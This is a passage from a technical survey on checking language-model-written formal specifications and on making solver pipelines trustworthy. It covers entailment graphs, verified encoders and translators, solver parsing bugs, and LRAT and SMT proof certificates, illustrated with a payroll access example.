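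Hiding the goal from the first model helps. When Amster and colleagues showed that model the goal, the share of unfaithful statements that the judge caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

The advantage shrinks as the judge improves. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, a single call without the list scored 91.4 to 94.8, and the two-step method came within a point of a single call with the list in every language. DeepSeek-v4-pro, a much weaker judge, gained up to 27.5 points over its plain single call. These comparisons used the version in which the judge also sees the formula, so the better version might keep more of its lead. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on model-written Lean statements, in which translating back did clearly worse than asking a judge directly.

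The benchmark is also rather easy. In Isabelle and Rocq, most unfaithful statements are negations of the correct ones. All the statements are short enough to read in one go, unlike the specification of a large system.

### Ordering the candidates by strength

Voting, round trips and claimcheck are all meant to find a formula that means exactly what the goal means. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) points out that many uses need only one direction of this equivalence. A company that enforces a rule needs a *sufficient* formula, one that allows only acceptable cases (S ⊆ W in the earlier notation). Someone who relies on the rule needs a *necessary* formula, one that allows every acceptable case (W ⊆ S). A sufficient formula that is stricter than the goal rules out some acceptable cases, which is inconvenient, but it allows no violations.

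In their method, as in voting, a model first writes several candidate formulas and a solver groups the equivalent ones. The solver then orders the groups by strength. Formula u is stronger than formula v if v is true whenever u is, but not the other way round. The result is an *entailment graph*, with an arrow, or edge, from each stronger candidate to each weaker one.

Suppose the payroll candidates are P, with all three clauses, and Q, with only clauses 1 and 2. P is stronger, so an edge runs from P to Q. The arrangements that Q allows and P forbids satisfy Q ∧ ¬P, which simplifies to O. So if P is safe to enforce, Q is also safe exactly when it is acceptable for operations to have access. Whether that access is acceptable is a far narrower question than whether Q captures the administrator's whole explanation, and a model with information about where the contractors belong should output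 "no".

In general, let s be the goal and ctx the *context*, the background facts that help fix what the goal means. The symbol ⊨ means "guarantees". A search for sufficient formulas moves down from a stronger candidate u to a weaker candidate v if a language model, called the *oracle*, answers yes to this question:

(v ∧ ¬u) ∧ ctx ⊨ s

The check is whether every case that v allows but u does not still meets the goal. If so, and u is sufficient, then v is sufficient too, because u already allowed all the other cases that v allows. The candidates where the search can go no further form the *sufficient frontier*, the weakest candidates that it has found safe to enforce.

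A second search goes up from the weakest candidates. It moves from v to the stronger u if the oracle accepts

s ∧ ctx ⊨ (v ⇒ u)

which asks whether the goal guarantees what u adds to v. This search ends at the *necessary frontier*, the strongest candidates that the goal is found to guarantee.

Let φ↓ be the sufficient frontier joined by "or", and φ↑ the necessary frontier joined by "and". The formula for what remains ambiguous is

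Amb = φ↑ ∧ ¬φ↓ ∧ ctx

Every situation that the context permits either satisfies φ↓ and meets the goal, fails φ↑ and violates the goal, or satisfies Amb, in which case the candidates leave open whether it meets the goal. If no situation satisfies Amb, the context fixes the meaning completely.

### The payment service

Acar and Goldweber's main example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." They consider five candidates:

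- *TLS+JWT*: both sides prove their identity with certificates (mutual TLS), and each request carries a signed token (a JWT) that authorizes payments.
- *TLS+IP*: mutual TLS, and each request comes from an approved network address.
- *TLS*: mutual TLS alone.
- *CRED*: every request must carry a valid credential of some kind.
- *COND*: every request that actually arrives carries a valid credential.

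TLS is stronger than CRED, which is stronger than COND. TLS+JWT and TLS+IP are both stronger than TLS, but neither is stronger than the other.

Suppose first that the service handles card payments on an open network, under an industry standard that requires proof of authorization for each payment. No list of approved addresses can cover all the legitimate customers, so the search discards TLS+IP. Moving from TLS+JWT down to TLS would let in requests without a payment token, which the standard forbids, so the oracle rejects that step. The upward search goes from COND to TLS+JWT because the standard requires each addition. Both frontiers consist of TLS+JWT, so there is no ambiguity.

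On a trusted internal network with no such standard, the downward search can drop the token, the address list and even mutual TLS before it reaches CRED. It stops there because of cases like a new service that checks no credentials but has not yet received any requests. That service satisfies COND, since no request has arrived without a credential, but not CRED. The upward search stops at COND because "all requests" does not clearly require a check before there is any traffic. The remaining cases, COND ∧ ¬CRED, leave the administrator to decide whether the rule already applies to a service that has received no requests.

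In the third context, regulations require two independent layers of protection. TLS+JWT and TLS+IP are both sufficient, and the upward search stops at TLS. In the ambiguous cases, every request uses mutual TLS, but at least one lacks a token and at least one comes from an unapproved address. It is unclear whether some other second layer would also be sufficient.

The upward step to TLS in this last context is doubtful, and one wrong "yes" is enough to put an unsafe formula on a frontier. A token combined with an approved address also makes two layers, without mutual TLS. If that combination counts, the goal does not guarantee TLS, and a customer who relied on TLS would be mistaken.

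### What the safety theorem guarantees

Acar and Goldweber prove that if the oracle is sound, every formula on the sufficient frontier is safe to enforce and every formula on the necessary frontier is safe to rely on. The downward search starts from the formula "false", which is trivially sufficient because it allows nothing. Each correct "yes" keeps the formula sufficient. A wrong "no" only ends the search early, at a formula that may be stricter than necessary. The search is guaranteed to find the weakest sufficient candidates only if the oracle is also complete. Acar and Goldweber checked the proofs in Lean.

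The theorem assumes nothing about the quality of the candidates. If none of them is sufficient, the search stays at "false" and should report that it has found nothing. However, as a shortcut, their program starts from the strongest candidates and assumes they are sufficient without querying the oracle. If every payroll candidate lacked clause 3, the program would return a specification without clause 3. If all the candidates were equivalent, there would be no edges, so the program would never query the oracle.

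The main test used 64 safety rules for Amazon's cloud services. In 44 cases all the candidates were equivalent, so every method gave the same result. For the other 20, an expert determined the right reading by deploying configurations that followed or broke each rule. The comparison included Universal Self-Consistency, in which a model sees all the candidates and picks the most consistent one, and a version without the graph, in which the same oracle judged each candidate as a whole.

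| Method | Matches the expert | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same oracle without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The unsafe share was 25% for majority vote, 10% for self-consistency and zero for the graph. The third row is the best evidence for the design, because the model was the same and only the questions differed. When the model judged whole candidates, its judgments were sometimes inconsistent: it accepted a weak formula but rejected a stronger one that implied it.

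One rule requires all methods of a web interface to have logging enabled. Four of the ten candidates expressed this as "if there are any methods, they all have logging", and three as "there is at least one method, and all of them have logging". Majority vote selected the first reading, which accepts an interface with no methods configured, although that counts as a violation on Amazon's cloud. Using the graph selected the second reading, and the graph's formula for the ambiguity simplified to "there are no methods".

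A larger test covered 152 statements, some of them original rules and the rest altered versions. A language model reviewed the graph's choices and flagged 13, which Acar and Goldweber then inspected. Three were unsafe because the oracle had wrongly answered yes. Two of these came from versions of one encryption rule, where the oracle accepted "enabled" as well as "ENABLED", although only the capitalized form turns encryption on. In the other 10 cases no candidate was sufficient, but the shortcut made the program return one anyway. The graph's choices were safe in at most 149 cases if those 10 count as refusals, and at most 139 if they count as errors. There may be more unsafe choices, because the reviewing model was the same model as the oracle and nobody inspected the choices it had not flagged.

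Safety alone is easy to achieve. Joining all the candidates with "and" would have passed the automatic safety check in all 152 cases, but would often have forbidden things that the rule allows. The match with the expert in 18 of 20 cases is therefore as important as the absence of unsafe choices.

### Asking about a concrete case

The administrator could settle many of these questions, but not by reading formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a tool that instead prompts the user about one specific situation. Monty translates statements about Java programs into assertions, which are conditions a computer can test while the program runs.

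Monty has a model write five candidate specifications. It translates each one back into words, and a model scores how well its clauses match those of the original goal, in both directions. Monty discards candidates with low scores and runs the rest against the program on automatically generated inputs. It then keeps the best-scoring candidate that passes and the best-scoring one that fails, because the program may have a bug and the failing candidate may be the faithful one. Keeping both avoids the problem from the previous section, where a pipeline that keeps whatever verifies favours specifications copied from faulty code.

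If both kinds of candidate remain, Monty looks for an input on which they differ. One example is the statement that after an element is inserted into a list at a valid position, the list holds that element there. Two candidates expressed this correctly for ordinary elements, but one crashed if the element was null, Java's marker for "no value". Monty's question is therefore whether the statement should hold when someone inserts null.

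On the main set of 416 statements, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder got 75% right on its first attempt. With Monty, 91.6% of the returned assertions were right, although the tool sometimes returned none. On 66 deliberately false or misleading statements, only 23% of the returned assertions were right with Qwen2.5-Coder and 61% with the larger GPT-oss. Liu and colleagues suggest that models tend to write assertions that look valid, even when the statement means something else.

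The evidence for the questions themselves is thin. Of the 541 statements, only 15 (with GPT-oss) or 16 (with Qwen2.5-Coder) led to a question in which one of the two candidates was right, and Monty ended up with the right one 13 times with each model. A program that knew the correct formula answered the questions in place of a user, so the experiment does not show how often people would answer correctly.

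Disagreement between translations can also reveal a case that the goal leaves undecided. One exercise in Dai and colleagues' test is to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word, but the correct result is not defined when the first word is empty. For this case, eight of ten specifications in one of their artificial languages gave "no", while all ten in the other gave "yes". The ordinary vote had strongly favoured "yes" and gave little sign of a problem. A single question to the exercise's author would settle the matter.

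For the payroll goal, a tool could ask the administrator whether it is acceptable for Operations to have access and nobody else. The administrator can answer this easily, even if they would never notice a missing ¬O. But the tool will find this question only if at least one candidate specification rules that arrangement out.

### The judgment that remains

The safety theorem for entailment graphs is about a formula s that faithfully translates the goal but that nobody has written down. If the oracle misreads the goal in the same way every time, the theorem still holds, but for a formula that expresses the misreading instead of the goal.

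Asking the oracle the same question repeatedly does not reveal this kind of error. In the test on 20 rules, the oracle answered each question five times and was unanimous in 86% of cases. But the same model had also written the candidates, so it could misunderstand a rule and then approve its own misunderstanding. As a more independent test, Acar and Goldweber took the expert's formula as the meaning of each rule and had a solver recheck the 30 "yes" answers. It found that 22 were right and one was wrong, and it could not decide the other seven because they depended on facts expressed only in natural language.

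That test depends on the expert having read the rules correctly. The other evaluations depend on similar judgments, such as the reference answers to a programming exercise or one researcher's reading of a Texas statute. If the user replaces the model, the person who knows the goal best makes the judgment, but people make mistakes too. For example, an administrator who has forgotten that the contractors belong to operations will say that access for operations is fine.

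## Translating a specification into solver input

A solver cannot read most specifications directly, even faithful ones. A SAT solver accepts only clauses over numbered variables, so other programs must first translate a rule about all employees, a loop or a machine integer into that form. A mistake in this translation gives the solver a different problem from the one the administrator approved.

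### "At most one group" as clauses

The payroll example needs such a translation for the claim that two groups is the minimum. To prove the claim, the pipeline adds the condition "at most one group gets access" and asks the solver for a certificate that no solution exists. Clauses cannot count, so the encoder forbids each pair of groups instead:

(4) ¬F ∨ ¬A

(5) ¬F ∨ ¬O

(6) ¬A ∨ ¬O

These three clauses all hold exactly when at most one letter is true. Clauses 1 to 3 require both F and A to be true, which clause 4 forbids, so the six clauses together have no solution.

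Suppose the encoder drops clause 4. The solver now finds a solution, finance and audit, and the pipeline presents it as an arrangement with at most one group. This is wrong, but anyone who counts the groups will notice. The pipeline also cannot prove its claim of optimality, even though the claim is true, because no certificate can refute clauses that have a solution. Dropping clauses cannot produce a false proof, because it can only add solutions, so a refutation of the remaining clauses also refutes the full set.

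Dropping clause 5 or 6 doesn't change the result here because ¬O already satisfies both, so a test on this example would miss the bug. The bug would appear if the contractors left operations and the company removed clause 3. Without clause 5, the solver could then select both finance and operations, violating the "at most one group" requirement.

A false proof of optimality requires a clause that excludes solutions the specification allows. Suppose again that clause 3 is removed, so operations alone is enough, but the encoder shortens clause 6 from ¬A ∨ ¬O to ¬O. The shortened clause excludes operations just as clause 3 did, so the solver returns a valid certificate for the false claim that no single group is enough.

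Three groups have three pairs, but 1,000 groups have 499,500, so encoders often add helper variables to keep the output short. *VeriTrans* (Liu and Srivastva, 2026) uses a common method, the Tseitin encoding, which adds a new variable for each part of a formula. For "x and y" the encoder adds a variable t with the clauses ¬t ∨ x, ¬t ∨ y and t ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y, which make t true exactly when x and y both are. A language model writes the formula and an ordinary program encodes it, so the same formula always gives the same clauses. Encoding bugs are still possible, but they are repeatable. On 2,100 test problems, the whole pipeline gave the right verdict for 99.8% of those with a solution and 89.1% of those without. Losing constraints anywhere in the pipeline would produce this pattern.

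### From a program to a formula

If the specification is about a program, the pipeline must combine the two into a *verification condition*, a formula whose truth for all values implies that the program meets its specification. Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers (2021), in *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)*, explain how the widely used verifier Boogie does this, with a small program as the example:

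```
assume i ≠ 0
j := 0
while i ≠ 0:
    if i < 5: j := j + 1
    i := i − 1
assert j > 0
```

The programmer supplies a *loop invariant*, a statement that should be true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is "j ≥ 0, and if i = 0 then j > 0".

Boogie first cuts the loop. It checks the invariant on arrival, then discards everything it knows about i and j except the invariant, follows one pass through the loop and checks the invariant again. Because that pass starts from arbitrary values, it stands for every pass. Next, Boogie removes the assignments by giving each new value its own name, so "j := j + 1" becomes the assumption j′ = j + 1. Finally it works backwards through the program. An assumption e followed by a requirement R becomes e ⇒ R ("if e, then R"), and an assertion e followed by R becomes e ∧ R ("e and R"). For one pass through the loop, the result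 amounts to:

j ≥ 0 ∧ (i = 0 ⇒ j > 0) ∧ i ≠ 0 ∧ (i < 5 ⇒ j′ = j + 1) ∧ (i ≥ 5 ⇒ j′ = j) ∧ i′ = i − 1

⇒ j′ ≥ 0 ∧ (i′ = 0 ⇒ j′ > 0)

The formula is true for all integers. If i′ is 0, then i was 1, which is less than 5, so j has just increased and is positive. To confirm this, the verifier uses an SMT solver to search for values that make the formula false. The formula is confirmed if the solver reports that none exist.

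Verification succeeds when the solver finds no counterexample, so the dangerous translation bugs are those that leave out cases. Suppose Boogie failed to discard earlier facts about j when it cut the loop. It would then check only an iteration that starts with j = 0, and would accept "j ≤ 1" as an invariant even though j ends at 4 when i starts at 4.

### Quantifiers and machine integers

Solvers often handle universal rules poorly, such as "no contractor may open payroll", which applies to every person. *Grounding* replaces such a rule with one copy for each relevant object, here one clause for each contractor on the staff list. If the list is out of date and omits a contractor, the solver input will lack the clause for that person.

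This problem arose with hierarchies in Cedar, the authorization language that AutoCedar writes. A Cedar group can belong to another group, but no group may contain itself, even indirectly. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that stating this rule for all groups leads to timeouts and "unknown" answers. Cedar's translator therefore states it only for the users, groups and resources that the policies under analysis can reach.

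Machine integers have a fixed number of bits and wrap around, so with 8 bits, 255 + 1 is 0. *Bit-blasting* replaces each number with its bits and each operation with a circuit. In the circuit for a + b, the lowest bit of the sum is true if exactly one of the lowest bits of a and b is true, and there is a carry if both are. Each later bit of the sum depends on the bits of a and b at that position and the carry from the previous position.

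The circuits must follow the conventions of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. Under these conventions, dividing an 8-bit number by zero gives 255, so an encoder for a programming language in which division by zero is an error must add a condition that rules it out. Philipp also found that the standard's definition of one remainder operation has a misplaced bracket and does not parse.

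### Proving the translator correct once

One remedy is to prove that the translator is correct for every input. Lean's bv_decide command includes such a translator for fixed-width integers, which Lean calls bit-vectors. According to the Lean documentation, the command assumes that the statement to be proved is false, simplifies the result, and converts it to a circuit and then to clauses. If a SAT solver shows that the clauses have no solution, it writes a certificate, which a checker proved sound in Lean examines. Lean's developers took the circuits from solvers such as Bitwuzla and Z3 and proved them correct in Lean, so Lean can combine all the steps into one proof of the original statement. If the clauses have a solution, the user gets a counterexample.

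Lean runs the certificate checker as compiled code for speed and accepts its result as an axiom, which adds the Lean compiler to the trusted base. Lean can avoid this by evaluating the check inside its kernel, but Kaufmann and Saccomani note that this method is intended for small computations.

*Interactive Bitvector Reasoning using Verified Bit-Blasting* (Böving, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) presents bv_decide as a practical tool. According to the abstract in the SPLASH 2025 conference programme, bv_decide solved more standard benchmark problems than the best earlier verified bit-blaster and verified more than 7,000 statements from the LLVM compiler.

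Mathematicians who prove theorems with SAT solvers need verified encoders. Such a proof consists of an argument that the theorem is true if a certain formula has no solution, and a certificate that the formula has none. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number (2024)* concerns the theorem that every set of 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, includes the corners of a convex hexagon with no other point of the set inside. The original proof only sketched the first part and left several gaps, which the 2024 paper fills using Lean. A separate verified checker confirmed the certificates outside Lean, and the paper adds the result to Lean as an axiom. *Biplanar graphs with independence number two are 9-colorable (2026)*, which proves a result about colouring networks, includes the encoding and all 3,275 refutations in a single Lean theorem.

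The first part is easy to get wrong because encoders add constraints to speed up the search. In the three-colour version of the colouring problem from the first section, no sum a + b = c may have all its members in one colour. Swapping two colours throughout a solution gives another solution, so the encoder may require the colours to first appear in a fixed order, which removes only duplicates. Manrique and Szeider (2026), in *LeanCSP*, constructed a similar-looking constraint that removes more, because it relies on a reversal that does not always turn one solution into another. For the numbers from 1 to n, this constraint leaves the answer unchanged for every n up to 12, so testing those cases would not reveal the error. At n = 13 it removes every solution, although some exist, and a solver then certifies a false result.

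Lean rejects this constraint because nobody can prove that the reversal preserves solutions. Verifying the correct constraint took 149 lines of general proof, plus 64 to 91 lines for each of five families of problems, and the proofs cover every size of problem in those families. Verified constraints of this kind reduced the solver's search by a factor of up to 20 million. Proving that two encodings of a problem are equivalent took from 653 lines for Sudoku to 1,791 for placing queens on a chessboard.

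### Cedar's symbolic compiler

Cedar's *symbolic compiler* translates access policies into SMT formulas. Vatsa and colleagues use it in AutoCedar to decide whether one policy allows only requests that another also allows, considering every request the data model can express.

Torlak's proof covers the full Cedar language. Let e be a policy expression and ε a concrete situation, meaning a request together with the data about users and resources. Let ε̂ be a symbolic situation in which some of these are unknown, and I a choice of values for the unknowns that turns ε̂ into ε. The compiler is correct if evaluating e in ε gives the same result as compiling e with the unknowns and then filling in the values:

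evaluate(e, ε) = I(compile(e, ε̂))

A first attempt to prove this directly in the verification language Dafny took about 8,000 lines, covered only part of Cedar and was hard to maintain. Torlak then split the theorem in two. *Interpretability* means that substituting values before compilation gives the same result as substituting them afterward, so I(compile(e, ε̂)) = compile(e, I(ε̂)). *Reducibility* means that if nothing is unknown, the compiler's output matches the evaluator's, so compile(e, I(ε̂)) = evaluate(e, ε). Combining the two equations to prove the theorem takes four lines of Lean.

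Suppose a policy allows access if the user's group g is finance or audit. When g is unknown, the compiler produces the formula "g = finance or g = audit". Setting g to operations makes the formula false, and the evaluator also returns false for a user from operations.

Even when the compilation is correct, the analysis can be wrong because the solver's answer may describe an impossible situation. In Torlak's example, a policy lets every user of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses, and the analysis looks for any request that the policy allows. The solver found one, but in its answer the course category "All" was its own ancestor. The grounded rules had not excluded this because the policy never uses the ancestors of "All". Another program corrects the answer by keeping the solver's values for everything the policy can reach and giving everything else no ancestors.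 Torlak proves that the result is always a possible situation in which the policy behaves the same way.

The analyses are therefore sound and complete if the solver is correct. When an analysis reports that a policy denies all requests, the policy allows no well-formed request, and when it reports a counterexample, the policy does allow that request. According to the documentation of Cedar's Lean code, the same guarantees hold for another analysis, which checks whether a policy always applies.

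The models took 158 hours to write and came to 2,239 lines, while the proofs took 505 hours and came to 21,747 lines. Later work took much less time. Five analyses for an Amazon service, including their proofs, took one working day. When Cedar gained new features, a small update took minutes and two larger ones took four and eight days. A developer new to Lean made one of the larger updates. The proofs also revealed subtle bugs, many of them in code that simplifies formulas.

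Amazon's production service runs a Rust version of the code instead of the verified Lean version, and developers compare the two every day on random inputs. Users must also trust the solver, because the analyses accept its answers without a certificate. The theorems cover only the translation of a policy into a formula, so checking the solver's answer about that formula requires other methods.

### Checking each translation

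Boogie is much less suited to a proof of this kind. It has more than 30,000 lines of C#, a language whose libraries lack a formal definition, and its developers had changed it more than 5,000 times by 2021. Parthasarathy and colleagues therefore used translation validation. Each time their version of Boogie verifies a program, it generates an Isabelle proof that this program is correct if its verification condition is true. They changed or added fewer than 250 lines in Boogie's existing files and put the rest of their code in a separate module.

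The proof follows the three steps described above and shows for each that if the output is correct, so is the input. Isabelle checks this using each step's input and output, regardless of how Boogie computed the output. To cut loops, for example, Boogie must find them in a program that may jump in and out of them. Proving that method correct in general would require a fair amount of graph theory, which the validation avoids because the proof for a particular program fails if Boogie cuts in the wrong place.

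Parthasarathy and colleagues collected 100 programs from Boogie's tests and obtained proofs for 96. They chose only programs that Boogie verifies and that had no unsupported features or could easily be rewritten without them. The 96% is therefore not an estimate of the success rate for Boogie programs in general. For ten other programs of 22 to 76 lines, the proofs were 1,534 to 4,753 lines long, and Isabelle took 19 to 53 seconds to check each one. They consider this acceptable because a developer needs the proof only for a version that is about to be released.

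Some of the translation remains trusted. The proof starts after Boogie has replaced procedure calls with their specifications and made some optimizations. It does not cover the translation into Boogie's language by tools such as Dafny, or the solver's verdict on the final formula. It also relies on a formal definition of Boogie's language, which Parthasarathy and colleagues had to write from the manual and the code. Philipp applies the same method to the last translation step of Verus, a verifier for Rust.

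The choice between the two remedies depends largely on how often the translator changes and who controls it. Torlak's proof took months of work and every new feature of Cedar needs new proof, but this approach adds no work for users per policy. Boogie's developers can change their code freely, but each program needs its own proof, and a user learns only at the end whether that proof succeeds. Both methods require trust in a proof assistant and a formal definition of the source language.

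Parthasarathy and colleagues also considered rewriting the verifier inside a proof assistant, but objected that this would restrict the choice of programming language and tools. Some newer projects accept this restriction. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier (2026)* uses Velvet, a verifier built as a Lean library, and a Lean theorem connects Velvet's verification conditions to program correctness. For a program that tests whether a number is not prime, Velvet produced 15 conditions, and automatic tools proved 14 of them. *Whiel (2026)* describes a similar system whose trusted base is the Lean kernel and the Lean definitions of its programming language and of correctness.

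Rebuilding the solver's proof in the original language can also reveal a bad translation. *LEAN-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) translates statements from Lean, which allows empty types, into SMT-LIB, where every type has at least one member. If a type of contractors is empty, "every contractor has access" is true but "some contractor has access" is false, while in SMT-LIB the second follows from the first. LEAN-SMT rebuilds the solver's proof in Lean step by step, and a step that assumes a type has a member fails unless Lean can prove that it does.

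### When tools read the same text differently

An encoder normally passes its result to the solver as text, which the solver may misread even if the encoder is correct. In November 2026 Philipp reported four tools that misread their input.

Sundance is a new SMT solver that writes proofs. In the SMT-LIB input language, the command "push" opens a temporary scope, and "pop" closes it and discards the assumptions made inside it. Sundance ignored both commands and treated every assumption as permanent. In Philipp's example, the input contains the assumption x = 1 inside a scope and x = 2 after the scope is closed. The answer should be x = 2, but Sundance reported that there was no solution and supplied a proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof, because it is valid for the problem Sundance solved, which differs from the one in the input.

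A payroll tool could easily run into this by opening a scope to test what would happen if operations had access, closing it, and then solving the original problem. Sundance would combine the discarded assumption O with ¬O and report that no arrangement exists.

The program drat-trim, which checks certificates for SAT solvers, read numbers with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it took −010 to mean −8. Philipp gave it a formula with two clauses, "8" and "-010", which require variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false. The formula has a solution, but drat-trim read the second clause as requiring variable 8 to be false, and accepted a one-line proof that there was none. Few programs write numbers this way, but someone could do it deliberately to get a false certificate accepted.

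The other two tools are solvers for bit-vectors, Boolector 3.2.4 and Bitwuzla 0.9.1. SMT-LIB's "let" gives temporary names to values, and if one "let" introduces several names, none of those names applies within the values. Philipp's example has an unknown 8-bit number a. A "let" then gives the name a to 5 and the name b to a, and the formula requires b = 0. Since b refers to the unknown number, setting that number to 0 is a solution. Boolector treated b as 5 and reported that there was no solution. Bitwuzla made the same mistake when the first value contained another "let".

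Bitwuzla 0.10.0 fixes the error, and Boolector is no longer developed. Sundance's maintainers planned a fix, while the maintainers of drat-trim had not replied three days after Philipp's report. Solvers also give wrong answers to problems they have read correctly, and checkers accept faulty proof steps, but no improvement in step checking would have exposed Sundance's mistake.

Philipp concludes that a checker must tie each certificate to the input as its own trusted parser reads it, including commands such as "push" and "pop". In Philipp's SMT checkers, a proof counts only if every assumption it uses is still in force at that point in the input. The theorem for the SAT checker starts from the input file itself, as a string of bytes b:

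accepted ⇒ there is a formula f such that parse(b) = f and f has no solution

A certificate for some other formula cannot satisfy this condition. The guarantee now depends on "parse" following the rules of the file format, which may be less clear than they seem. Philipp compared two verified SAT checkers on 14,555 cases and found six differences in how they read files, although they agreed on every verdict. Philipp then wrote a single grammar for both.

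If the encoder is a Lean program, even the parser need not be trusted. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) either states the theorem directly about the encoder's output or has Lean prove that every clause in the parsed file occurs in that output. This proof fails if a clause was changed. It allows missing clauses, because a refutation of some of the encoder's clauses also refutes the full set. If clause 6 reached the solver as ¬O after the company had removed clause 3, Lean would reject the file, because the encoder's output contains no clause ¬O.

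## Certificates for a solver's answers

A solver can give a wrong answer even when it receives the right clauses. If the answer is a solution, a short program can check it regardless of how the solver found it. The program substitutes the solver's values into each clause and tests whether the clause is true. For a plan, the program simulates the actions in order from the starting situation and tests whether the result meets the goal.

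A claim that no solution exists, or that none is better than the one found, needs a derivation. Checking every combination of values is impractical, since even 1,000 true/false variables have more than 10³⁰⁰ combinations.

### Unit propagation and LRAT

Each entry in a clause is a *literal*, which is a variable or its negation. At least one literal in every clause must be true, so if all but one are false, the last one has to be true. *Unit propagation* repeats this inference until it yields nothing new or reaches a conflict, which is a clause whose literals are all false.

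To prove that no single group is enough for payroll, the encoder in the previous section combined the three original clauses with three that allow at most one group:

(1) F ∨ O

(2) A ∨ O

(3) ¬O

(4) ¬F ∨ ¬A

(5) ¬F ∨ ¬O

(6) ¬A ∨ ¬O

Unit propagation alone shows that the six clauses have no solution. Many SAT solvers can record such arguments in a format called LRAT (short for "linear resolution asymmetric tautology"). With F, A and O numbered 1, 2 and 3, the whole certificate is one line:

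`7 0 3 1 2 4 0`

The line adds a clause numbered 7. Nothing comes before the first 0, where its literals would be, so this is the *empty clause*, which no values can make true. The numbers between the zeros are *hints*, the earlier clauses that the checker should use, in order. The checker confirms that clause 3 makes O false, that clauses 1 and 2 then force F and A to be true, and that every literal in clause 4 is then false. It does not use clauses 5 and 6.

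Most certificates need intermediate clauses. Philipp gives an example with the clauses (1) x ∨ y, (2) x ∨ ¬y, (3) ¬x ∨ y and (4) ¬x ∨ ¬y. No clause has a single literal, so unit propagation can't start. The certificate first adds the clause x, with hints 1 and 2. To check this, the checker assumes x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes both literals of clause 2 false. So x must be true, and the clause x is added as clause 5. The next line adds the empty clause with hints 5, 3 and 4. A SAT solver learns clauses like this during its search anyway, so it can write a certificate by logging them.

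The older DRAT format has no hints, so its checkers must search for the clauses to use. Hints make the checker simple enough to be fully proved correct. LRAT certificates also contain lines that delete clauses, which saves a lot of memory. In a 491 GB certificate that Szeider examined, at most 0.2% of all the added clauses were in use at any time.

LRAT also permits some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable t and add the clause t. The earlier clauses do not imply t, but none of them contains it, so any existing solution still works with t set to true. Solvers use such *RAT steps* to exclude symmetric copies of solutions, among other things.

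The format is sound because a list of clauses that has a solution still has one after every line. Additions preserve at least one solution, and deletions only remove requirements. A list that contains the empty clause has no solution, so if the proof reaches one, the original clauses had no solution either.

Certificates can be extremely long. Szeider solved the empty-hexagon problem from the previous section again, in 312,418 parts, and the certificates came to 174 TB. Lean checked them as the solver wrote them, so nobody had to store them. On a sample of the parts, checking took about a quarter as much computing time as solving. All the certificates passed, but Szeider does not claim the combined theorem, because an early version of the import tool gave Lean inconsistent axioms.

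### Certificates for SMT answers

An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with *theory solvers*, which implement the rules of equality, arithmetic and other subjects. The SAT solver treats each basic statement, such as x > 0, as a true/false variable. If it makes both x > 0 and x < 0 true, a theory solver excludes that choice by adding the clause ¬(x > 0) ∨ ¬(x < 0), called a *theory lemma*. The certificate can therefore resemble an LRAT certificate, with a justification for each lemma.

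Lemmas about equality use *congruence*, the rule that equal inputs give equal outputs. Suppose a and b are two accounts of the same person, and p(a) means that account a may open payroll. The statements a = b, p(a) and ¬p(b) contradict each other. Philipp, whose AI agents extended the solver z3 to write certificates, gives the full eight-step certificate for this case. A congruence step adds the clause "a ≠ b, or p(a) and p(b) have the same truth value". Another step splits "have the same truth value" into ordinary clauses, and unit propagation then reaches the empty clause.

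Formats differ in how much of this reasoning they record. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the proof-writing solver from the previous section, which ignored "push" and "pop". The paper's example derives g(f(b)) = u from e = u, e = g(f(a)) and a = b. This takes two congruence steps, from a = b to f(a) = f(b) and from there to g(f(a)) = g(f(b)). Sundance's certificate contains one lemma with the three starting equalities and the conclusion, and the checker has to work out the steps between them. Philipp's format includes those steps, which makes certificates longer but leaves the checker less to do.

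Linear inequalities have a very compact certificate. Suppose the solver must show that no numbers satisfy both

x ≥ 2y + 3

2x ≤ 4y + 5

Doubling x ≥ 2y + 3 gives 2x ≥ 4y + 6. Together with 2x ≤ 4y + 5, this means 4y + 6 ≤ 4y + 5, and so 6 ≤ 5. The certificate needs only the multipliers, 2 for x ≥ 2y + 3 and 1 for 2x ≤ 4y + 5. The checker multiplies, adds, and confirms that the variables cancel and leave a false statement. The multipliers, called *Farkas coefficients*, can't be negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. Gyula Farkas proved that suitable coefficients exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution in the real numbers.

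Certificates for whole-number problems need an extra rule. No whole number satisfies both 2x ≥ 1 and 2x ≤ 1, but no Farkas coefficients can refute these inequalities because they have the real solution x = ½. Philipp's format has a rounding step that turns 2x ≥ 1 into x ≥ 1 and 2x ≤ 1 into x ≤ 0, after which the coefficients 1 and 1 are enough to refute them.

The Alethe format, which began as the solver veriT's private format and now has 103 rules, handles this less well. One rule records Farkas coefficients, but another lets the solver state any valid fact about integer inequalities without hints. In *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*, Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues count such a step as a *hole*, because filling it in could require enormous work.

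A solver can apply a universal rule to any particular case. From the rule "no contractor has access to payroll", for example, it can derive "Dana is not a contractor, or Dana has no access to payroll". The certificate gives the rule and the name, and the checker substitutes the name into the rule. This check is easy, but finding the few useful cases is hard and takes up most of the solver's work on program-verification problems. A statement such as "some contractor has access to payroll" lets the solver introduce a name for that contractor, but the checker must confirm that the name is new. If the solver reused "Dana", the proof would assume something about Dana that is not in the input.

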